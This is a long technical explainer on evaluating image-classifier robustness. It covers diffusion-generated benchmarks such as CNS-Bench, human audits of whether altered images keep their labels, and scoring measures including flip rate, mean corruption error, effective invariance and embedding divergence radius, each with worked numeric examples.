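Suppose 100 images out of 1,000 have lost their class. The CNS-Bench filter leaves 12 of these bad images and removes 108 good ones, while the CLIP filter leaves 10 and removes 324. The good images that the CLIP filter removes tend to be the hard ones. ResNet-50 lost less accuracy on the CLIP-filtered images than on the hand-labelled ones, while its results with the CNS-Bench filter were close to its results on the hand-labelled images. In a later human check of 300 images from the finished benchmark, 1% had lost their class.

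The filter still affects the results. The benchmark keeps a seed only if the images at all six slider settings are valid, which left 192,168 of the 420,000 images. If a dog disappears under the snow at the highest level, its milder versions are removed too. The benchmark therefore favours pictures whose object stays recognizable under strong edits, and these may also be easier for classifiers at the lower levels.

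#### Failure points and changing rankings

Because each picture exists at several levels, Dünkel and colleagues can record its failure point, the lowest level at which the classifier gives a wrong answer:

$$s_{\text{fail}}=\min\{s: f(X(s))\neq c\}$$

Here $X(s)$ is the picture at level $s$ and $c$ is its class. A classifier that labels a snowy whippet correctly up to level 1.5 and incorrectly at level 2 has a failure point of 2. The distribution of failure points shows how a classifier deteriorates. Failures under snow accumulated gradually, but many failures on cartoon images occurred around 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may be switching to "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. If so, some of those answers are defensible. A classifier that makes a mistake at 0.5 has a failure point of 0.5 even if every later answer is right.

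They tested more than 40 classifiers. The table gives the percent accuracy of six of them, averaged over all 14 shifts. DeiT3 is a vision transformer with a newer training recipe, and the ViT in the table was trained only on ImageNet.

| Classifier | Unedited | $s=1$ | $s=1.5$ | $s=2$ | $s=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| ConvNeXt, base | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
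| DeiT3, base | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| ViT, base | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 |
| CLIP, large | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |
| DINOv2, large | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |

ResNet-50 led CLIP by four points on unedited pictures but trailed it by ten at the highest level, so a test at only one level could have favored either classifier. Rankings can also change within a single shift. Under the painting style, ViT did better than the other architectures at low levels and worse at high ones, whereas under the cartoon style the order stayed the same.

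The figures for CLIP and DINOv2 need some caution, because the filter probably favours these models. It uses networks from the same two families and keeps pictures in which those networks still detect the class. Dünkel and colleagues excluded ImageNet-trained networks from the filter to avoid this kind of bias, but that protects only the comparison among ImageNet-trained classifiers.

Dünkel and colleagues also compared their weather images with real ones from OOD-CV, a collection of photographs taken under unusual conditions. A ResNet-50 trained on that collection's ordinary photographs kept its accuracy near 95% on generated weather up to $s=1.5$. On the real photographs, its accuracy was 70% in snow, 66% in rain and 63% in fog, although the fog figure comes from only 24 pictures. They attribute the gap to other difficulties in the real photographs, such as hidden objects and poor image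 quality. The generated weather may also be too mild or too tidy, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

They also acknowledge that Stable Diffusion has learned which things tend to appear together, so a snow slider may change the light, the background or the animal's coat as well. A failure on the snowy picture then can't be attributed to snow alone.

### Cost and control compared with ordinary augmentation

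Training the 1,400 sliders took about 2,000 hours on graphics processors, and generating the images took another 350. That is 3 seconds per image for generation alone, or 44 seconds per usable image counting training and discarded images. A program can rotate or blur a photograph in milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

| | Rotation, blur, colour | Diffusion resampling | CNS-Bench sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
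| What the tester sets | Exact angle, width or factor | Amount of noise | Type of shift and slider level |
| What changes | The same property in every image | Whatever the model fills in | The chosen condition, with side effects |
| Main threat to the label | Lost content, usually easy to foresee | A sharp picture of something else | An object the slider has distorted |
| Preparation | A few lines of code | A ready-made model | 1 to 2 hours of training per class and shift |

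Sharing the CNS-Bench images saves others the work of training a slider, but it also makes the images more likely to end up in classifiers' training data. They are attractive as training material. When Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a mixture of these images and ImageNet photographs, its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a separate set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, rose from 27% to 38%.

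Using a diffusion model for a change that a formula can make exactly, such as blur or a tilt, adds computation and artefacts for no benefit. No such formula exists for new poses, coats or weather, and a modest test of these with a diffusion model is practical. At 3 seconds per image, resampling 5,000 photographs at three noise levels takes about 12.5 hours on one graphics processor. Repeating the test with a second generator of similar speed doubles the time.

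## Checking that altered images keep their label

An altered image that no longer deserves its label can turn a correct answer into a recorded error. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of the altered images that keep their label. Suppose also that 8% of all altered images have lost theirs, and that the classifier rightly abandons the old label on 90% of those. The measured error rate is

$$0.92\times 0.05+0.08\times 0.90=0.118$$

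or 11.8%, more than twice the true rate. A better classifier, wrong on only 1% of the valid images, would still score 8.1%, so most of its fivefold advantage would disappear. The flip rate has the same problem, because a prediction ought to change when the class does.

Write $v$ for the invalid share, $e$ for the error rate on valid images and $a$ for the share of invalid images on which the classifier drops the old label. The share of recorded errors that come from invalid images is then

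$$\frac{va}{va+(1-v)e}$$

This is 61% for the first classifier and 89% for the second, so a tester who inspects only the errors will find far more invalid images than one who inspects a random sample of the same test set.

### How images lose their label

Whether a crop removes the object depends on the sizes of the crop and the object. If an object in the middle of the picture spans 30% of its width and height, a random crop that keeps 70% of each side always contains the whole object. A crop that keeps 30% of each side, or 9% of the area, misses it completely 27% of the time. Torchvision's default training crop can be even smaller, so a tester who uses it will produce some pictures that show only background.

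A 6 becomes a 9 when turned upside down, but few photographed objects change class this way. However, *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images* (Boger and Firestone, 2026) uses visual anagrams, which are pictures that people interpret differently when the orientation changes.

Like the green tomato, a recoloured bird may fit a broad category but not a narrow one. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, illustrate their image generator with a yellow bird recoloured blue in one version and red in another, and give its class as "bird". ImageNet has no "bird" category, but it does have "goldfinch" and "indigo bunting", and a goldfinch turned blue is no longer a good example of a goldfinch. Blur can also remove the eye ring or wing bar that distinguishes two similar species.

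A generator can replace the object, as strong diffusion resampling may do, or turn one kind of ray or shark into another. When a tester blurs a photograph, they still know what was in front of the camera, even if nobody can see it any more. But a generated picture doesn't record a real scene, so its correct label depends on what competent viewers see in it.

### Photographs with several correct labels

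Many ImageNet photographs show more than one category but carry a single label. A picture labelled "desk" may also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, each of which has its own category. If a crop keeps little except the monitor, "monitor" is the right answer, yet it counts as an error. The tester can avoid this by asking people to tick every category that applies to the altered image and counting any of those as correct.

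Strong cropping during training harms accuracy on some classes much more than on others. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported in 2022 that adding random crops to the training of a ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy on the ImageNet class "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. Kirichenko and colleagues later found that most of the classes harmed by augmentation were ambiguous, often appeared together with another class, or differed from another class only in fine details. Both results concern training, but cropped test images from classes like these are also the most likely to have the wrong label.

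Such damage can be hard to see in an average. If cropping invalidates the labels of 40% of the images in five of 100 equally sized classes and none in the others, only 2% of all labels are invalid. Reporting accuracy for each class therefore requires checking the labels class by class.

### An audit by people

1. Draw images at random from every combination of change and severity, before looking at any predictions. With 18 combinations, 100 images each and three raters per image, this means 5,400 judgements, or 7.5 hours of work at five seconds each.
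2. Mix in unaltered photographs. Some original labels are wrong, and the alteration shouldn't get the blame for those.
3. Hide the original image, the classifier's answer and the name of the change. Somebody who has just seen the sharp photograph of a whippet will recognize the same dog in a blur that would defeat anyone else.
4. Ask which category the image shows. Offer the original label, the categories most easily confused with it, "something else", "nothing recognizable" and "unsure". A yes-or-no question that names the expected class invites a yes.
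5. Find raters who can tell the classes apart. Most people can't distinguish 120 dog breeds.
6. Calculate the invalid share twice, once with the unsure cases as valid and once with them as invalid. Dropping them would remove the images most likely to have a label problem.
7. Audit a second random sample, drawn only from the recorded errors.

The second sample makes it possible to correct the error rate. In the opening example, the first sample would show that 8% of the whole set is invalid, and the second would show that invalid images account for 61% of the errors. The corrected error rate is $0.118\times 0.39/0.92$, which brings it back to 5%.

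Raw agreement between raters can look better than it is. If each of two raters answers "valid" 90% of the time regardless of the image, they will agree on 82% of images by chance. Fleiss' kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_c}{1-P_c}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_c$ the agreement expected by chance. With 90% observed agreement, kappa here is only 0.44. A low kappa doesn't prove that the raters were careless, since a few disagreements are enough to pull it down when nearly all images are valid. It is best to report both figures.

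The share of invalid images also needs a confidence interval. If raters find 2 invalid images among 100, the exact binomial 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. At the upper end, if a classifier drops the old label on 90% of invalid images, its measured error rate would be overstated by more than six percentage points. If raters find no invalid images among 100, the upper limit is still 3.6%. To show that the share is below 1%, the tester needs about 370 images with no invalid ones.

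### Audit results for generated test images

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues compared three types of generator in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024): variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. They started from generated images that the classifier labelled correctly. A genetic algorithm then altered the generator's input, kept the versions that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the expected class, and stopped when the classifier first made an error.

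Two people judged each image, from a pool of 364 recruited through a crowdsourcing site. They saw only images that had fooled the classifier. For the ImageNet tasks, they chose from the expected class, the eight classes the classifier predicted most often, another object or no object. An image counted as valid if both people placed it in the task's domain, and as label-preserving if it also kept the original class. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion with the larger of two step sizes. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

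| Task | Images that fooled the classifier | Valid | Valid with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN digits | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 |

On SVHN, only 4 of the 95 apparent failures were clear errors by the classifier. Some others may also have been real errors, because the last two columns leave out images on which the two people disagreed. The teddy bear row is more worrying for a tester who relies on a quick look, because nearly all of those images showed a recognizable object, but almost half of the valid ones no longer showed a teddy bear. Weak guidance may have contributed, since its strength during the search was only 1.4, compared with 7.5 in CNS-Bench.

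DILLEMA uses one model to caption a photograph, a language model to rewrite the caption in a way meant to preserve the label, and a diffusion model to draw the new scene along the edges of the old one. Baresi and colleagues made 125,000 ImageNet variants this way, without searching for classifier errors. Five people judged each audited image, and at least four had to agree. In a random sample of 300, only one image no longer matched its label. The exact confidence interval for the mismatch rate has an upper limit of 1.8%.

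In a second audit, of 100 images that a ResNet-18 had misclassified, about 17% were invalid, which is hard to reconcile with the single invalid image in the random sample. The network misclassified 53% of all variants, so if 17% of those were invalid, at least 9% of all variants were invalid. The random sample should then have contained about 28 invalid images instead of one, a difference far too large to be due to chance in that sample. Perhaps the 100 errors were an unusually bad selection, or the raters applied a stricter standard to them. The figure of 99.7% valid images isn't safe to rely on until someone explains the difference.

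Baresi and colleagues correct their main result for invalid images. They multiply the average error rate of three networks, 47.0%, by the valid share of the audited errors and get 38.9%. But that share comes from ResNet-18 alone. A stronger network makes fewer real errors while the number of invalid images stays the same, so a larger share of its recorded errors will be false. If 9% of the variants are invalid and ResNet-152 predicts something other than the original label for all of them, they account for about 22% of its errors.

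*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, which attaches a small trainable network to a diffusion model. For each image, HyNeA adjusts that network until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer, while a penalty on pixel differences keeps the result close to the starting image. People judged that 79% of the resulting ImageNet images kept their label, compared with 46% for the diffusion method of Maryam and colleagues and 29% for Mimicry, an older generator that blends two images.

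The ranking fits the design, since HyNeA changed the images least, but the percentages are uncertain. The 20 usable responses covered 20 HyNeA images and four from the rival diffusion method. If 16 of 20 images kept their label, the 95% interval would run from 56% to 94%. Kappa, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.34. The raters had to say whether a named class was present, and the ten classes included an electric ray, a stingray and three kinds of shark, which many people would struggle to tell apart.

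Most of the gap between 99.7% and these lower figures probably comes from how the images were chosen. The 99.7% comes from a random sample, whereas the lower figures come from images selected because a classifier no longer predicted the original label. Searching for such images makes this selection effect stronger, because actually turning a hen into a cock is one of the easiest ways to make a classifier stop predicting "hen". The categories matter too, as the difference between pizza and teddy bears shows. A tester therefore can't assume that another study's share of invalid images applies to their own test, even if both used the same generator.

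### Automatic checks and their circularity

*DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) describes human checking as difficult to scale, but also warns that invalid images distort assessments of a model. Its method searches for images on which two classifiers disagree. It can find these images without labels, but deciding which classifier is right still requires a label.

The CNS-Bench filter combined two kinds of automatic check, text-image similarity and a comparison of image features with the original. Text-image similarity is more flexible because it needs only a caption, while the feature comparison may also reject a legitimate new background. An object detector can confirm that an object such as a teddy bear is present and show where it is, but only for classes it was trained to detect.

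Checks of realism don't show whether an altered image has kept its label. Maryam and colleagues rejected automatic validators that test whether an image resembles the training data for this reason. A 9 that has been altered into a perfect 4 easily passes such a test. Weissl and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.82 between FID and human ratings of realism, across different settings of their method. That may justify using FID to tune a generator, but an image labelled "electric ray" is still a bad test image if it shows a realistic stingray.

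All of these checks rely on neural networks, which may share the weaknesses of the classifier under test. Take 1,000 images with the rates from the opening example, so that 80 are invalid and the classifier is wrong on 46 of the 920 valid ones, a true error rate of 5%. Suppose an automatic check removes 72 of the invalid images but also removes 30 of the 46 valid images that the classifier gets wrong, because the same textures confuse both networks. About 23 recorded errors remain among 898 images, a rate of 2.6%. The check has therefore replaced an estimate more than double the true rate with one that is about half of it.

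The check is most circular when the tested classifier does it. Weissl and colleagues accepted a starting image from ImageNet's classes only if the classifier still detected the intended class. This is reasonable when searching for changes that make the classifier fail, because the search has to start from a correct answer. But it would be useless for measuring how often the classifier fails on generated images, because it excludes those failures in advance.

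Automatic checks are still useful for deciding which images people should look at. The tester can send people every image the check rejects and a random sample of those it accepts, then estimate how often the check wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts an image. CNS-Bench used hand-labelled images to estimate both kinds of mistake for its filter. Crops can be checked without a second network. If somebody has drawn a box around the object in the original photograph, the tester can calculate what share of the box remains in the crop.

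### Human accuracy as the reference

An altered image can keep its label and still be hard to recognise. People may agree that a foggy picture probably shows a lorry, yet miss many such lorries when they have to name them without help. The fairest standard for a classifier is therefore people's accuracy on the same altered images when they choose from the same list of possible answers.

Human accuracy needs to be measured at every severity of distortion. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) compared people with fine-tuned networks on distorted images and found that human accuracy fell significantly at each step of shape distortion. At the mildest level, the median accuracy was 81% for people and 76% for GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network. GoogLeNet was wrong on about a quarter of the images when judged by their original labels, but it was only five points less accurate than people.

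The question people are asked also affects the result. In the experiments of *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), people chose a category for each image and had to guess if unsure. This makes their answers comparable with those of classifiers, which always answer, but an "unsure" option works better for a label audit. For its object and texture images, the study kept only those that all four tested networks had classified correctly. The networks therefore started with no errors on these images, but the selection also favored images that are easy for networks to classify.

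Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much wider comparison in *iScience* in September 2026. They tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some versions were black silhouettes, which keep only the outline. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or filled the frame with many small copies of objects, which keeps the inner detail but destroys the overall outline.

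No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and all of them did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object. The human results make it possible to attribute these failures to the networks, since otherwise the outlines might just have carried too little information. Pure silhouettes are rare in photographs, although an animal against a bright sky comes close, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about error rates in ordinary use.

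*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports a related test, in which an object has the outline of one category and the surface texture of another. When the images had no shading to suggest depth, people identified the shape in 87% of trials and five leading networks did so in 35%. People were told to judge either shape or texture, while the networks only had to classify the picture. But the networks named either the shape or the texture in only 61% of trials, so the difference in instructions can't explain the whole gap.

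People don't always recognize altered images better than models do. Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) tested rapid recognition of partly covered objects and found that vision-language models did better than people on heavily covered images, while the accuracy of most models trained only on images fell sharply. The short viewing time probably made the task harder for people, so a tester who wants to know what is visible at all should give them more time. If a classifier still names the covered object more often than people do, its answers should count as correct, because the uncovered photograph shows what the object is.

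## Scoring sensitivity and choosing the sample size

After people have checked the labels, the tester runs the classifier and records the results in a table with one row for each photograph and one column for each change. The tester can score this table in many ways, and these can give very different impressions of the same classifier. The table also contains less information than its size suggests, because a classifier that gets one version of a photograph right or wrong tends to do the same on the others.

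An invented example shows both problems. A tester takes 500 photographs and makes 20 versions of each, using four changes (cropping, rotating, blurring and recolouring) at five severities. Every version keeps the original photograph's label. Classifier A's predictions fall into five patterns.

| Photographs | Prediction on the original | Predictions on the 20 versions | Flips per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
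| 340 | Right | Always right | 0 |
| 70 | Right | Wrong twice | 2 |
| 40 | Right | Wrong 14 times | 14 |
| 30 | Wrong | Always the same wrong class | 0 |
| 20 | Wrong | Right 6 times, a different wrong class 4 times | 10 |

### Accuracy under change, and the drop

Accuracy under change is the share of altered images that the classifier labels correctly. With $n$ photographs, $k$ versions of each, and $t_{ij}$ for the $j$-th change to photograph $x_i$, it is

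$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{f(t_{ij}(x_i))=y_i\}$$

Classifier A gets 8,420 of 10,000 predictions right, or 84.2%. On the originals it scored 90.0%, so the absolute drop is 5.8 percentage points. Dividing this by the original accuracy gives a relative drop of 6.4%. The same result can also be reported as a 58% rise in the error rate, from 10% to 15.8%.

Readers often have to work out whether a paper is reporting an absolute or a relative drop in accuracy. Liu and colleagues write that glass blur reduces the accuracy of a CLIP classifier on ImageNet by 9.4%. Their table shows accuracy falling from 68.4% to 59.0%, which is a drop of 9.4 percentage points, or 13.7% in relative terms.

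Accuracy under change is the right score for estimating how often users will get a correct answer. The drop in accuracy isolates the effect of the changes, but it favours classifiers that do poorly on the original images. Suppose classifier B scores 88.0% on the originals and 86.7% on the altered images. Its drop is 1.3 points, partly because it classified fewer of the originals correctly, and a classifier that guesses at random has no drop. Effective robustness, which a later section covers, is meant to correct for this.

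### Flip rate

The flip rate compares each prediction with the one on the original photograph and ignores the label:

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{f(t_{ij}(x_i))\neq f(x_i)\}$$

Classifier A changes its answer 900 times, a flip rate of 9.0%. In 700 cases a right answer becomes wrong, in 120 a wrong answer becomes right, and in 80 one wrong answer replaces another. The absolute drop is the first group minus the second (7.0 − 1.2 = 5.8 points), so it is smaller than the flip rate. If the first two groups were the same size, accuracy would not change, however many predictions did. *The ICL Consistency Test* (2023) describes the same problem in language models, which can reach equal accuracy under two equivalent instructions while answering different questions correctly.

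A low flip rate can also be misleading. A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture has a flip rate of zero, but with ten equally common classes it is wrong 90% of the time. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found a milder case in OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans with four classes. Under six slight changes, including a 2-degree rotation and light JPEG compression, a ResNet-50 kept its prediction 93% of the time but was right on only 62% of the scans. The scans are so small that the rotation left every one unchanged, and leaving it out raises the flip rate from 6.8% to 8.2%.

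An average over several changes can hide large differences between them. The table gives Kalita and Singh's flip rates for four convolutional networks on small CIFAR-10 pictures and on larger photographs of scenes.

| Change | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | Scenes, 150 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 21.7% | 3.2% |
| Rotation, 2 degrees | 9.8% | 5.2% |
| Blur, $\sigma=0.5$ pixels | 9.1% | 2.5% |
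| Noise, $\sigma=0.01$ | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Brightness, 10% higher | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Contrast, 10% higher | 2.5% | 1.1% |

They altered the pictures before enlarging them for the networks. JPEG works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, each a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture. This probably explains much of the difference in the first row.

The flip rate is useful when there are no labels, or when unstable answers are themselves a problem, as in a phone app whose answer keeps changing while the user holds the camera still. If labels are available, the tester should also report accuracy.

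### Worst-of-20

Classifier A is right on all 20 versions of 340 photographs, so its worst-of-20 accuracy is 68.0%. That is 22 points below its accuracy on the originals, almost four times the average drop. Most of the difference between the two drops comes from the 70 photographs with two errors each, which add 1.4 points to the average drop but 14 points to the worst-of-20 drop.

*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) discusses a similar score, which counts a group of closely related test examples only if the model gets every member right. It proposes judging that score against what is possible at the same accuracy. With 8,420 correct predictions, a classifier could be right on all 20 versions of between 0 and 421 photographs. Classifier A's 340 is towards the upper end, so its errors are fairly concentrated.

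The score treats a photograph that fails once like one that fails 20 times, so the average belongs next to it.

### Mean corruption error and flip probability

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a score in which hard corruptions, such as dense fog, would not count for more than easy ones. They divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the top-1 error of classifier $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

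$$\text{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7%. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on unaltered images:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

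The two versions can give opposite results. Suppose a reference network has an error of 20% on the original photographs in the example and 25% on the altered ones. Classifier A's corruption error is then 15.8/25, or 63%, which is clearly better than the reference. Its relative corruption error is 5.8/5, or 116%, which is worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar difference in real networks, where the mCE fell considerably from AlexNet to ResNet but the relative score hardly improved, so most of the progress came from better accuracy on ordinary images.

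An mCE doesn't show how often a classifier fails, because each corruption error is divided by AlexNet's. A corruption error of 75% could mean that the classifier is wrong on 30% of images and AlexNet on 40%, or that the classifier is wrong on 60% and AlexNet on 80%. The score is mainly useful for comparison with published results, and the raw error rates should be reported with it.

With $m$ sequences of $r$ frames, the flip probability that Hendrycks and Dietterich use for ImageNet-P is

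$$\text{FP}=\frac{1}{m(r-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{r}\mathbf{1}\big\{f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big\}$$

They then divide the classifier's flip probability by AlexNet's and call the result the "flip rate", which can therefore exceed 100%.

The score depends on whether each frame is compared with the previous frame or with the original. The first comparison measures flicker, and the second measures how often the change alters the answer. Suppose a classifier answers "dog" for the first 15 frames of a 31-frame sequence and "cat" for the rest. Its answer changes on one of 30 steps, or 3%, but differs from its original answer on 53% of the later frames. If it alternates between "dog" and "cat" throughout, the figures are 100% and 50%.

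Hendrycks and Dietterich also propose a top-5 distance for applications that show users several suggestions. It adds up how far the first five classes move in the ranking, not counting movement below fifth place.

### Change in confidence

Confidence here means the softmax score of the predicted class. The flip rate counts a flip from 51% "dog" to 51% "cat" the same as one from 95% "dog" to 95% "cat", although the second is more alarming. Azulay and Weiss therefore reported two numbers for their one-pixel shifts: the share of images whose top class changed, and the average absolute change in the probability of the original top class. When they shifted a random crop, these were 14% and 0.058 for one ResNet-50. For a ResNet-50 from a different software package, the top class changed on only 6% of images, so a test report should identify the exact weights as well as the architecture.

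Tracking the score of the original class is usually the better way to measure a change in confidence, because it detects when the classifier switches to another class with equal confidence. Azulay and Weiss use this method. If 80% "dog" becomes 80% "cat", the score for "dog" falls to at most 20%, a change of at least 0.6. Kalita and Singh instead compare the highest score before and after the change, whichever class has it, so their confidence deviation in this example is zero.

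Confidence scores are also hard to compare between networks. Hendrycks and Dietterich leave them out because networks differ in calibration, meaning how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

Flips and confidence are closely related. Kalita and Singh prove that a change can flip a prediction only if

$$\gamma\le\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

where $\gamma$ is the top class's lead over the runner-up in the raw scores before the softmax, and $\Delta$ is the list of changes in those scores. If the lead is 3 and the change has length 2, no flip is possible, because $\sqrt{2}\times2$ is only 2.83. Predictions with a large lead therefore tend to be stable, whether or not they are right.

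This limits what stability can show about a single prediction. Kalita and Singh tried to detect errors on unaltered images with a score that combined stability and confidence deviation. The score's AUC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence alone, even though it required running the network on six extra images. Flip rates are useful for measuring sensitivity but are a poor way to decide which predictions to trust on unaltered images.

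### Effective invariance

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, combine agreement and confidence in one score. If $\hat p$ is the confidence on the original and $\hat p_t$ the confidence on the altered image, effective invariance is

$$\text{EI}=\begin{cases}\sqrt{\hat p\,\hat p_t} & \text{if the predicted class is the same}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

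If a classifier predicts "dog" with confidence 0.9 before the image is changed and 0.7 after, it scores 0.79. If its confidence is 0.3 both times, it scores 0.3, even though neither the prediction nor the confidence has changed. Deng and colleagues designed the score this way because they don't regard agreement at low confidence as strong invariance.

An alternative to the effective invariance score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two complete lists of class probabilities. The divergence can be small when both lists are nearly flat, even if the top class changes. Across 150 ImageNet models, both measures correlated with accuracy on the ordinary validation images. On three harder test sets, effective invariance under rotation still had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy, while the divergence had correlations between −0.30 and 0.13.

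Effective invariance needs no labels, but a classifier that always predicts the same class still scores a perfect 1 if it is fully confident. Overconfidence also raises the score. For example, doubling all the raw class scores makes every prediction more confident without changing the predicted class. The score is therefore best for comparing models with similar calibration when labels are missing.

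### Curves over severity

Every average over severities gives each level some weight, usually an equal one. A curve shows the levels separately.

| Accuracy at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 88.2% | 87.2% | 85.2% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 84.2% |
| Classifier B | 87.6% | 87.4% | 87.0% | 86.4% | 85.1% | 86.7% |

B's 2.5-point lead comes almost entirely from the upper levels. If 60% of real photographs resemble level 1, 25% level 2, 10% level 3, 4% level 4 and 1% level 5, the weighted averages are 87.3% for A and 87.4% for B, a negligible difference.

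A curve still hides which photographs fail at each level, which the failure points in CNS-Bench record.

### Scores on internal representations

Many vision systems use a foundation model, a general-purpose network that turns each image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Other programs use the embedding to classify the image or estimate distances. The model alone may have no classes, so it makes no class predictions that could change. Liu and colleagues (2026) instead measure how far apart the embeddings are for altered versions of an image. They scale every embedding to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere.

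Let $u_1,\dots,u_m$ be the embeddings of the versions, including the original. The three scores are

$$R_{\cos}=\frac{1-\min_{i,j}\cos(u_i,u_j)}{2},\qquad R_{\text{euc}}=\frac{\max_{i,j}\|u_i-u_j\|_2}{2}$$

$$R_{\text{ball}}=\min_{c}\max_i\|u_i-c\|_2$$

$R_{\cos}$ is based on the widest angle between any two embeddings, and $R_{\text{euc}}$ on the largest distance between them. $R_{\text{ball}}$, which Liu and colleagues call DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. For all three, a higher number means less robustness.

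$R_{\cos}$ and $R_{\text{euc}}$ contain the same information. For vectors of length 1, $\|u-v\|^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$, so $R_{\text{euc}}$ is the square root of $R_{\cos}$. For example, if the widest angle is 30 degrees, $R_{\cos}$ is 0.067 and $R_{\text{euc}}$ is 0.259.

Liu and colleagues require five properties of a good score:

1. It lies between 0 and 1.
2. It doesn't fall when the tester allows a wider range of changes.
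3. It is 0 if no change affects the embedding.
4. It is 1 if some set of the embeddings is spread so evenly that they sum to zero.
5. It stays the same if someone rotates the whole embedding space.

Only the ball radius has all five properties. Three embeddings spaced 120 degrees apart around a circle sum to zero, but $R_{\cos}$ is 0.75 and $R_{\text{euc}}$ is 0.87, while the ball has radius 1. This matters little in practice, because by Jung's theorem the ball radius is never more than about 1.41 times $R_{\text{euc}}$, and Liu and colleagues say that none of their tests came near that extreme.

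Each score depends on the most extreme versions, so the tester has to include them. Under JPEG compression, the average radius for one CLIP model levelled off with five equally spaced quality settings but needed about 20 random ones. Equal spacing always includes both ends of the range, while five random draws miss the strongest tenth of it 59% of the time.

#### Results for CLIP and DINOv2

The study tested four CLIP models and two DINOv2 models under nine changes: JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, elastic warping, fog, frost, Gaussian noise and glass blur. Within CLIP, vision transformers had smaller radii than convolutional networks of similar size. Larger CLIP models generally had larger radii than smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 model had smaller radii than the other. Neither family was better overall. On ImageNet, a DINOv2 model had a smaller radius than a CLIP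 model of the same size under JPEG compression (0.038 versus 0.084) but a larger one under defocus blur (0.146 versus 0.108).

These comparisons between models are less certain than they look, because the same distance can affect classification differently in different embedding spaces. A shift of 0.1 may be harmless in a space where the classes are far apart but cause errors in one where they are close together.

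Within one model, the scores did track accuracy. Liu and colleagues built one classifier on CLIP and another on DINOv2, and accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. Across the nine changes, the correlation between average radius and loss of accuracy was 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the classifier and dataset. With only nine points, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 0.98. The two measures also didn't rank the changes identically. On ImageNet, defocus blur gave the CLIP model its largest radius, but glass blur reduced its accuracy the most.

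In another experiment, they retrained the CLIP model to keep the embeddings of altered images close to those of the originals. Without a second training goal to preserve the old embeddings, the radius fell to 0.01, but the model became almost a constant classifier, with an ImageNet accuracy of 0.16%, barely above guessing among 1,000 classes. With both goals weighted equally, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0%. An embedding score should therefore be reported with accuracy, just as a flip rate should. It is most useful for identifying, without labels, which changes deserve a full test.

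### How much 10,000 predictions are worth

Classifier A's flip rate of 9.0% is an estimate, and another 500 photographs would have given a slightly different one. The usual formula for the standard error of a share, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, gives 0.29 percentage points for $N=10{,}000$, or a 95% margin of 0.6 points. But the formula assumes 10,000 independent predictions, and a photograph that flips under one blur will probably flip under the next.

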